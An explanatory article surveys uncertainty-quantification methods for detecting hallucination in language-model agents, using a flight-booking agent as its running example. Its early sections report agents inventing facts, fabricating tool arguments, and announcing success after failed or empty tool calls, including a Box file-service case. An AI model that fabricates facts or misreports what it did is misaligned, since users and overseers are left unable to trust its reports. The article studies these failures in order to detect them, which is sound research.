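# Uncertainty quantification for reducing hallucination in language-model agents

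## What is a hallucination in an agent, and what would a useful confidence score tell us?

Uncertainty quantification estimates how likely a prediction is to be wrong. With language models, it is mainly used to detect hallucinations. A hallucination is a claim stated as fact, or an action taken as justified, without support from the world, the sources or the model's own record. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which contradict or invent facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt, the supplied documents or the model's own reasoning. Most of this research concerns a single answer to a single question. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions such as tool calls or messages and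 reading the results. Its mistakes do more harm because an unsupported statement at one step becomes input to the next, and because some actions are hard to undo.

### A flight-booking agent and three errors

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a flight-booking agent as its worked example. In a version of that example, a user asks for a flight from Boston to Lisbon and gives no dates, so the agent's first action is to ask for them. The user answers that they want to fly out on 12 May and back on 16 May. The agent calls a search function with the cities and dates, and the airline's database returns three flights with prices. The agent picks one, calls a booking function with the flight number and the passenger's ID, reads the confirmation code and reports back.

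Oh and colleagues describe this loop with three quantities. At turn $i$ the model draws an action $A_i$ from a probability distribution that depends on the state $E_{i-1}$ and the last observation $O_{i-1}$. A fixed rule updates the state to $E_i$, and the user or tool returns a new observation $O_i$. The state includes the log of everything exchanged so far, which the agent can read in full, and the contents of the database, which it sees only through tool calls. The trajectory is the ordered record of actions and observations. The database determines whether the seat is really booked, and the agent's only evidence for that is what the tools returned.

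Suppose the user asks, before paying, whether the fare is refundable. The search result lists only times and prices, but the agent invents a fact, replying that the user can cancel free of charge within 24 hours. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) recorded the same behaviour in a simulated office. A colleague asked the agent which department had organised a meeting, and the agent's record didn't contain the answer. DeepSeek-chat replied that it was Engineering, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked its user.

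A wrong tool argument is harder to spot. For example, the user writes 12 May and the agent searches for 21 May, or the agent fills the passenger-ID field with a number nobody supplied. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) uses the term "tool calling hallucinations" for incorrect, omitted or fabricated parameters. A call with the wrong date is still well formed, so the database runs it and returns real flights for the wrong day.

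Another kind of hallucination is the false report, in which the booking call returns an error, or nothing at all, and the agent writes "Your flight is booked." *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) describes a real case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to gather files into a shared hub on the file service Box, without documentation for the interface. The model tried the wrong function, got empty responses and announced success. The benchmark detected this because it compares the database before and after the run and does not use the agent's account of events.

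Zhang and colleagues call an action hallucinated when it rests on fabricated or misperceived information, and they sort such actions by what they contradict: the task instructions, the history of the run, or the current observation. Other errors are not hallucinations. If the agent reads all three prices correctly and still picks a poor connection, it has planned badly. If the user mistyped the date, the booking is wrong but the agent has not hallucinated. Confidence scores seldom distinguish hallucinations from other errors, since researchers usually test them against labels of right or wrong.

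To measure how often models fail in this way, Zhang and colleagues froze agent runs just before a risky step and asked each model for the next action. Models with complete results hallucinated in 29% to 44% of cases. The researchers chose these moments because they provoke hallucination, the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the judging model agreed with human labels only about three times in four. The results show that the problem was common across model families, but they don't measure how often an agent hallucinates in ordinary use.

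### From logits to tokens

Whatever the agent emits, a chat message or a date inside a function call, is text, and the model produces it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each next token the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every candidate in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

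The software then samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. The temperature, $T$, is a setting that the developer or user chooses. Suppose the agent is filling in the day of departure, and the candidates "12", "13" and "21" have logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the distribution and raises the probability of "12" to 87%, while raising it to 2 flattens the distribution and reduces that probability to 51%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the top candidate approaches 100%. Because temperature changes the probabilities without changing the order of the candidates, a token probability means little unless we know the temperature used.

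At a temperature of 1, this agent will write "21" about one time in eleven. Nothing in the text shows that the token's probability was 9%, and the agent treats it as the date in every later step.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. An answer of four tokens at 90% each has a probability of about 66%. This is the probability of one exact wording, and the same fact can be worded many ways, so "12 May" and "May 12th" divide the probability between them. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. Their token probabilities match real frequencies well, but they produce mostly gibberish.

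### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Their explanation of such errors has two parts, one about pretraining and one about grading.

In pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge body of text by having it predict the next token. Kalai and colleagues show that errors follow even if that text contains none. They compare generation with an easier task: given a plausible statement, decide whether it is valid or an error. The test set for this task is half valid statements, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half errors, drawn uniformly. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a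 probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate on "is it valid?", and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The miscalibration term $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability of statements above the threshold under the model and their total probability in the training text.

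The factor of 2 comes from the composition of the test set. An error that the classifier accepts makes up only $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test set, but the model must generate it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. For valid statements that the classifier rejects, the argument instead relies on $\delta$ being small, which means the model places about as much probability below the threshold as the training text does. Few valid statements fall there, so most of that probability is on errors.

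A model can learn to tell valid spellings from invalid ones because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues show that for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining is at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound uses this share because of an estimator of Alan Turing's, in which the share of items seen once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new.

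Kalai and Vempala had already proved a simpler version, without prompts or "I don't know" answers. In that version, a calibrated model hallucinates on arbitrary facts at a rate close to or above the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. This lower bound falls as miscalibration rises, so it does not imply that a model must hallucinate once further training has moved it away from calibration.

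A program that answers from a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training doesn't push models toward saying "I don't know" when they are unsure because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. Under that scoring, a guessed birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing has the higher expected score however unsure the model is. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave a little.

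OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion, gives results from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, o4-mini scores −51 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4.

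The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then scores $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ on average, which is positive exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75, and 9 for 0.9.

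Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than refusing every question. In the same experiment, GPT-5 answered each question twice and withheld its answer if the two disagreed. This lowered its accuracy, the ordinary grading measure, from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised its score with a one-point penalty from 0.05 to 0.28.

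The claim about grading has weaker support than the pretraining floor, which is a theorem under idealised assumptions. The benchmarks do reward guessing, but Kalai and colleagues trained no model under different scoring to see whether it would guess less, so their claim is an argument from incentives.

Agents face the same incentive. *Agent-Diff* fails a run for any unintended change to the database, which is stricter than most tests, but it also fails the run whether the agent deletes the wrong file or stops to say it can't tell which file the user meant. Missing knowledge may also drive agent hallucinations. When Pysklo and colleagues gave their agents the relevant documentation, the share of runs that a language model labeled as containing a hallucination fell by 21 percentage points.

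### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, is calibrated if, among all cases with score $p$, a fraction $p$ turn out right. An agent told to book only when it is more than 75% sure needs a calibrated score, so that 0.75 means a 75% chance of being right. But a score can be calibrated without helping to find errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a constant score can be perfectly calibrated. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but the score doesn't help identify the wrong 30%. Separating right cases from wrong ones is a different property, called ranking.

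Suppose the flight agent makes 100 bookings and gets 70 right, and three methods score the same bookings. The first gives every booking 0.7. The second gives 0.9 to 60 bookings, of which 54 are right, and 0.4 to the other 40, of which 16 are right. The third sorts the bookings into the same two groups but inflates their scores, from 0.9 to 0.99 and from 0.4 to 0.90.

| Scoring method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Bookings made at a threshold of 0.5 |
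|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (0.7) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 100, of which 70% right |
| Sorted (0.9 / 0.4) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 60, of which 90% right |
| Inflated (0.99 / 0.90) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 100, of which 70% right |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups cases with similar scores, takes the gap between average score and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For the inflated scores the gaps are 0.09 and 0.50, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.50, or about 0.25.

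The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower is better. For a booking scored at 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the booking is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking, so the sorted scores have a lower Brier score than the constant ones even though both have an ECE of zero.

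AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Constant scores tie every pair, so their AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. The sorted scores give the right booking the higher score in 62% of pairs and tie in 34%, so their AUROC is 0.62 + 0.34/2 = 0.79. Inflating the scores doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change the AUROC.

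In selective answering, an agent answers or books only when its score is above a threshold, and otherwise declines or hands the case to a person. With the sorted scores, a threshold of 0.5 allows 60 bookings, of which 90% are correct. With the inflated scores, that threshold allows every booking, though raising it to 0.95 would leave the same 60. Someone with past results can correct the inflated scores by mapping 0.99 to 0.9 and 0.90 to 0.4. No such mapping can make the constant score separate correct bookings from wrong ones, which is a reason to worry more about poor ranking than about poor calibration.

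All of these measures work less well for agents than for quiz questions. Lin and colleagues note that ECE requires each prediction to be marked right or wrong, which is often impossible halfway through a run, and that its value depends on how predictions are grouped. AUROC can be high for a score that only tracks trajectory length, since lengths vary widely and may be correlated with failure. Selective answering doesn't account for the consequences of stopping midway, such as when the outbound flight is paid for but the return isn't booked.

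A score also needs a clear target, which can be one step ("this search has the right dates"), a final message, or the whole run. Oh and colleagues ask that uncertainty over the full trajectory be lower, on average, for runs that succeed than for runs that fail. This is a requirement about ranking and doesn't address calibration. Lin and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the score at each checkpoint estimate the chance that the run will succeed and be calibrated separately for that checkpoint. For the flight agent, the most important checkpoint is just before the booking call, when it can still check the date with the user in one message.

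## What separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and how is each estimated?

Suppose a user tells the flight agent, "Book me to Portland." There is a Portland in Oregon and another in Maine, and the agent can't work out which one the user means, however much it knows about airlines. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from ambiguity or chance in the task itself. Later the user asks whether the fare is refundable, and the airline's rule never appeared in the model's training data. The question has a definite answer, so this uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from missing knowledge, and the agent could remove it by checking the airline's website.

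A model may split its probability evenly between two answers under either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, so the agent can't tell them apart from a single confidence score. It needs to distinguish them because the user can clarify an ambiguous question, while a document can supply a missing fact.

The same problem arises with individual tokens. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, by Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), contrasts two prompts. Only one word fits after "Vänern is the largest lake in", so a model that divides its probability among several words there lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural, and even a perfect model would spread its probability among them. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) describes a reasoning task in which the model wrote the word "At" with a probability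 of only 0.252, perhaps just because other openings would have worked as well.

### Splitting the entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For answers with probabilities $p_i$, it is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. Entropy is 0 bits when one answer has probability 1, and 1 bit when probability is split evenly between two answers.

The standard way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty is to compare several models that all fit the training data. Where the data settle a question, the models should agree. Where the data are silent, each model fills the gap in its own way. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, $x$ for the question and $y$ for the answer. Then, as Lin and colleagues set out,

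$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is an average over models, weighted by how plausible each one is given the training data. The total is the entropy of the models' averaged probabilities, and the aleatoric term is the average of their individual entropies. The difference is the mutual information $I$ between the answer and the choice of model, which measures how much the models disagree.

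Suppose two equally plausible models, A and B, each give a probability that the fare is refundable:

| Model A | Model B | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same average and the same total, so telling them apart requires the individual models' predictions. Every term in the last row is zero, even if the fare is actually non-refundable. The epistemic term measures disagreement among the models, so it does not detect an error they all share.

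A deployed agent normally runs on one model. With a single $\theta$ there is nothing to average, so the aleatoric term equals the total and the mutual information is zero. If that model splits 50/50 on the fare rule, the formula counts the full bit of entropy as aleatoric, as it does for Portland. Sampling more answers doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because the answers all come from the same distribution.

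In image recognition, researchers solve this with a deep ensemble, training the same network several times from different random starting points. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) point out in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* that language models are too large for this, since in many settings even five copies won't fit in memory. Most of the methods below are attempts to get a similar comparison with fewer computing resources.

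### Making several models out of one

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes each large weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small correction, so the layer uses $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ is tall and narrow and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 65,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. These small matrices form an adapter. A developer can build an ensemble by training several adapters from different random starts and attaching each in turn to one shared copy of the large weights. Wang and colleagues found that such ensembles consistently improved both accuracy and uncertainty estimates, with almost the same computational overhead as the original model.

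Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, applied the entropy formula to ensembles of this kind. They fine-tuned the open model Mistral-7b on three sets of multiple-choice questions, covering common sense, social science, and science and engineering. Each answer was a single token, so they could calculate the entropies directly from the output probabilities. They used the two terms to track what the model learned during fine-tuning and to judge how hard each subject was for it, rather than to pick out wrong answers. The method requires access to the weights, a training set, one training run per adapter, and one pass through the model per adapter for every question. All the adapters share the same pretrained weights, so the ensemble may agree on a mistake the model learned in pretraining.

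*TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the training by adding random low-rank noise to the weights of the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The original model writes a solution to a mathematics problem, and several noisy copies then assign probabilities to each of its tokens. The entropy formula gives total, aleatoric and epistemic values for each token, and summing each type over the tokens gives the solution's scores. On three sets of mathematics problems, the epistemic score identified wrong solutions better than the baselines did. The method still needs access to the weights and extra computation for every noisy copy. The researchers also choose the strength of the noise, so the epistemic score measures how easily small changes to the weights change the model's prediction for a token, which is only a stand-in for what the training data left uncertain.

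### Varying the question

Many developers reach their model only through an API and can't touch its weights. For them, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, keep the model fixed and vary the question. A language model first writes several clarifications $C$ of the user's request. The answering model then responds to each clarified version several times, and a language model groups answers that mean the same thing, so that the share of answers in each group can serve as its probability. The decomposition becomes

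$$H(Y\mid X) = \underbrace{I(Y;C\mid X)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\big[H(Y\mid X,C)\big]}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The two terms have swapped roles. Disagreement between versions of the question now measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the average entropy within each version measures epistemic uncertainty, which remains once the question is clear.

For "Book me to Portland", the clarifications are "Portland, Oregon" and "Portland, Maine". If the agent always picks the airport PDX for the first and PWM for the second, the total entropy is 1 bit, each version has an entropy of zero, and the whole bit is aleatoric. For the fare rule, the model splits 50/50 however the question is reworded, so the whole bit is in the remainder.

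Hou and colleagues assume that ambiguous input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, so they treat the remaining uncertainty as epistemic. They acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition. The remaining uncertainty also includes randomness from sampling, which *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* proposes to count as a third component, alongside ambiguous input and gaps in knowledge.

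The researchers tested whether the aleatoric term was higher for ambiguous inputs than for clear ones, so AUROC here measures how well a score separates ambiguous from clear inputs, not right from wrong answers. With GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4 writing the clarifications, the method's AUROC was 0.72 on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of factual questions labeled for ambiguity. Semantic entropy, the entropy over the meanings of sampled answers, reached 0.55. The researchers also built a makeshift ensemble by changing the worked examples in the prompt. Its aleatoric term reached only 0.54 and averaged the same for ambiguous and clear questions.

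On AmbigInst, a set of deliberately vague instructions generated with ChatGPT, the method reached 0.81. Replacing the generated clarifications with the datasets' own raised the two results to 0.90 and 0.97, which means much of the error came from clarifications that the language model failed to generate. Many ambiguities in AmbigQA become apparent only after reading a Wikipedia page or two. A gap in a model's knowledge can therefore hide an ambiguity, since a model with no information about Portland, Maine, can't offer it as a possible reading.

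Those results are now history, because they come from GPT-3.5 and later methods have built on them. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, object to the grouping step, in which two answers either mean the same or don't. "Extremely high" and "somewhat high" temperatures are neither identical nor unrelated. Their spectral method keeps the clarifications but replaces the groups with degrees of similarity:

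1. A language model writes up to ten clarifications, and the answering model gives ten answers to each.
2. An embedding model turns every answer into a vector, and a kernel function scores each pair of answers for similarity, with 1 for identical answers.
3. The scores form a matrix. Dividing it by the number of answers makes its eigenvalues add up to 1, so they behave like probabilities.
4. The entropy of those eigenvalues, known as von Neumann entropy, measures how varied the answers are.

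With two answers of similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. Identical answers have an entropy of 0 bits and unrelated answers have 1 bit, as with grouping. For a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. The epistemic estimate is the entropy of the answers within each clarification, averaged over the clarifications. Subtracting it from the entropy of all the answers together gives the aleatoric estimate. The method needs only the model's text output, but it can take 100 answers per question, whereas semantic entropy used ten.

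Users can't tell from a single score for the whole request which words to change. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) divides the aleatoric uncertainty among the ambiguous phrases. The system finds these phrases, writes possible readings of each, and collects answers for every combination of readings. Each phrase's share is its Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. With two phrases, this is the average of the entropy reduction from clarifying the phrase first and the reduction from clarifying it second. The shares add up to the total aleatoric uncertainty. This method also needs only the model's text output, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three phrases with three readings each make 27 combinations, and each combination needs several answers.

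Both groups also ran clarification ensembling, the method of Hou and colleagues, as a baseline. The table gives AUROC for detecting ambiguous input:

| Test set | Answering model | Tested by | Clarification ensembling | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 | Hou and colleagues | 0.72 | – |
| AmbigQA | GPT-4 | Lee and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.66 (Shapley) |
| AmbigQA | GPT-5.4 mini | Lee and colleagues | 0.65 | 0.64 (Shapley) |
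| AmbigQA | Phi-4 | Walha and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.69 (spectral) |
| AmbigQA | Llama 4 Maverick | Walha and colleagues | 0.60 | 0.60 (spectral) |
| AmbigInst | GPT-3.5 | Hou and colleagues | 0.81 | – |
| AmbigInst | Phi-4 | Walha and colleagues | 0.72 | 0.86 (spectral) |
| AmbigInst | Llama 4 Maverick | Walha and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.86 (spectral) |
| AmbiEnt | GPT-5.4 mini | Lee and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.78 (Shapley) |

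Later tests of clarification ensembling on AmbigQA all scored below its original 0.72. They used different models and set-ups, so they are not exact replications, but a developer can probably expect a score between 0.6 and 0.7 on similar questions. The newer methods gain little on AmbigQA but make large gains on AmbigInst, where the ambiguity is explicit, and on AmbiEnt, which uses ambiguous sentences to test whether one statement follows from another.

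Walha and colleagues tested their aleatoric score on ambiguity and their total score on predicting wrong answers, but did not test the epistemic score separately. The total score did well on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Phi-4 and 0.85 for Llama 4 Maverick. Clarification ensembling scored slightly lower, at 0.89 and 0.83.

### Predicting where a larger model would be sure

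To test an epistemic score directly, researchers need examples where they know the uncertainty is epistemic. Ahdritz and colleagues found such examples by running the same text through LLaMA models with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters and looking at tokens where the smaller model was uncertain, with an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. If the larger model's entropy was near zero, the token was knowable, so they counted the smaller model's uncertainty as epistemic. If the larger model was just as uncertain, they called the uncertainty "aleatoric-like". They used Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that the larger model could not have memorized the text.

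They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the small model's internal activations, to predict these labels without access to the large model. On new Wikipedia text, the probe had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a threshold on the small model's entropy. The same probe scored between 0.79 and 0.88 on code, parliamentary proceedings and question-and-answer forums, so it had learned more than patterns specific to Wikipedia.

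The test was easier than real use because the researchers left out tokens for which the large model's result fell between the two categories. Accuracy dropped from around 85% to around 75% when they put those tokens back. The labels also count gaps in the large model's knowledge as aleatoric uncertainty. If neither model has learned the airline's fare rule, the probe's training data will label that gap aleatoric, as in the Portland example. Training the probe requires a larger model and access to the small model's activations, but the trained probe adds almost no computation to running the small model.

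These LLaMA models date from 2023. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs neither the larger model nor the training. The method prompts the model with a yes-or-no question about whether it can answer a query accurately, then reads the probability of "yes" from several layers and token positions in a single pass, before the model has written anything. This also requires access to the model's internal states.

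The method mostly targets epistemic uncertainty, because its test questions have definite answers. The researchers treat a question as within the model's knowledge if the model answers it correctly when always choosing the most probable token. For Phi-3, the smallest of their three models, AUROC was 0.65 on TriviaQA and 0.61 on science questions. Reading the "yes" probability from only the last layer and token did equally well on both sets, so the extra layers didn't help in these tests.

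### Asking again with an answer in the prompt

Yadkori and colleagues (2024) estimate epistemic uncertainty by repeating a question with the model's earlier answers in the prompt. The more those answers shift the later ones, the more of the uncertainty must be epistemic. For example, a request to name a UK city has many right answers, and a model that knows the country's cities has no reason to favor Leeds because the prompt already contains "Leeds". But if a model doesn't know the fare rule, a prompt that already contains "It is refundable" may well sway its answer. The method gives a bound on epistemic uncertainty, not an exact value, and Lin and colleagues list it among the substitutes for a true ensemble.

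To test a related idea, Ahdritz and colleagues first trained a small model on two types of artificial questions. One type had a fixed answer that the model could memorize, while the other had a new random answer each time. When the prompt contained a suggested answer, the model adopted it for the first type, whether or not it was correct, and ignored it for the second.

For real text, they built a new prompt for each of the small model's most probable next tokens. Each prompt contained the original text followed by that token, a marker for the start of a new document, and the original text again. If any of these prompts made the model nearly certain, they treated its original uncertainty as epistemic. This method needs token probabilities and one extra pass per candidate token, but no training.

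The method reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71 on the LLaMA models, measured against the larger model's labels, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for plain entropy. Removing the marker between the two copies lowered the AUROC for one pair of models from 0.68 to 0.56. On Pythia, another family of open models, the method did no better than plain entropy, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54. How readily a model copies seems to carry some information about its epistemic uncertainty, but much less than its internal activations do.

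### Reading logits as evidence

Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. In the earlier departure date example, logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) treats the discarded size as the amount of evidence behind a prediction.

The approach takes the $K$ highest logits $a_1, \dots, a_K$, with sum $a_0$, as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities, and its parameters work like counts of past observations. The two kinds of uncertainty for a token are then

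$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_k (a_k+1)}, \qquad \text{AU} = -\sum_{k} \frac{a_k}{a_0}\big(\psi(a_k+1)-\psi(a_0+1)\big)$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) falls as evidence accumulates. It is 3/6, or 0.5, for logits of 2, 1 and 0, and 3/36, or about 0.08, for 12, 11 and 10. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the entropy expected under the Dirichlet distribution.

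This method needs only one pass through the model, so it uses the least compute of these methods. It requires the raw logits, though, because their overall size can't be recovered from an API that returns only probabilities. It also isn't obvious why the size of the logits should track knowledge, since pretraining scores a model on its probabilities, and adding the same constant to every logit leaves those unchanged.

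Zhou and colleagues tested how these scores change when the prompt includes information such as a retrieved document. They took 3,000 questions from two datasets that come with supporting passages, and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the passages to contain plausible falsehoods. Three open models, Fanar1-9b, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, answered each question 15 times each with no passage, the correct passage and the false passage. The researchers then selected the questions on which a passage changed the answers from mostly wrong to mostly right, or the reverse.

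When a correct passage fixed wrong answers, epistemic uncertainty fell, as it should. When a false passage turned right answers wrong, epistemic uncertainty stayed low or fell further in all three models, most sharply in Gemma. It should have risen, because the passage contradicted what the model had learned. For example, the researchers asked Qwen who the president of the United States was. Without a passage, its top logit was about 31, for "Joe". With a passage stating that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model adopted the false name, and its top logit rose to about 45.

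A false passage supplies as much evidence as a true one by this measure. If the flight agent retrieves an outdated refund page, the page may lower the agent's epistemic uncertainty while leading it to a wrong answer.

The scores were also weak at detecting errors in general. Across three datasets and three models, combining the two uncertainties predicted wrong answers better than the average token log-probability did in only three of nine cases. The combined score's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.79, compared with 0.70 to 0.83 for classifiers trained on the models' internal activations, averaged over several tokens.

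## Does the distinction hold up for language models and agents?

Every method for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty depends on a definition of the two terms, and researchers don't agree on one. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought, some of which contradict each other even on very simple problems. The researchers conclude that the distinction doesn't suit language-model agents.

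### Conflicting definitions

Two definitions of epistemic uncertainty can rank the same cases in opposite order. Some researchers measure it by how much the plausible models disagree, as the entropy formula does, and others by how many models remain plausible. Suppose a learner has worked out that the fare is either certainly refundable or certainly not. Under the first definition, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum of 1 bit. Under the second, it is close to zero because only two of infinitely many models remain. If every refund probability from 0 to 100% were still equally plausible, the second definition would put uncertainty at its highest, while the entropy formula would give only 0.28 bits.

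Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. Suppose a developer fits a straight line to ticket prices that follow a curve. Some error will remain however much data the developer collects. Researchers who define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model of the chosen type can't remove will call this error aleatoric. Others will call it epistemic, because a curved model would remove it. In another position paper, Jimenez and colleagues (2026) argue that ignoring such errors makes estimates of aleatoric uncertainty too high and estimates of epistemic uncertainty too low.

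One reply is that the competing measures quantify different things. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives them from a loss function, the rule for scoring a prediction against an outcome. Logarithmic loss gives the entropy formula, while squared error gives variances. The expected value of the chosen loss under the models' own predictions splits into three terms. The aleatoric term is the average spread within each model's prediction, and the epistemic term is the disagreement between models. The third term is the gap between the models' average prediction and the truth. It covers the errors that all the models share, and nobody can calculate it without knowing the truth.

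This explains why entropy-based and variance-based measures differ, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the fare rule. For any choice of loss, the epistemic term measures disagreement, so it is always larger for the two extreme models than for the even spread. Developers still have to decide which meaning they want.

Even with an agreed formula, the two estimates may measure the same thing. Kirchhof and colleagues cite rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between them, where 1 means that both rank all examples in the same order. Their source, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), gives a range of 0.78 to 0.99 for twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. That study tested image classifiers, so the numbers don't carry over directly to language models.

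Some of this correlation is real, since ambiguous images are less common in ImageNet and models therefore learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and a score measuring how far an image lay from the training images. They therefore blame the decomposition formulas, not the data. The distance score was the best at detecting corrupted images, but it had been tuned on that level of corruption, and its lead vanished at the next level up. This pair is only a start, but using separate scores for separate tasks looks more promising than splitting one total in two.

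### Questions with several right answers

Some questions have several right answers, and no clarification will reduce them to one. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, give the example of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. They compare the model's probabilities $p$ for the possible answers with a true distribution $p^*$:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log_2 p(y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

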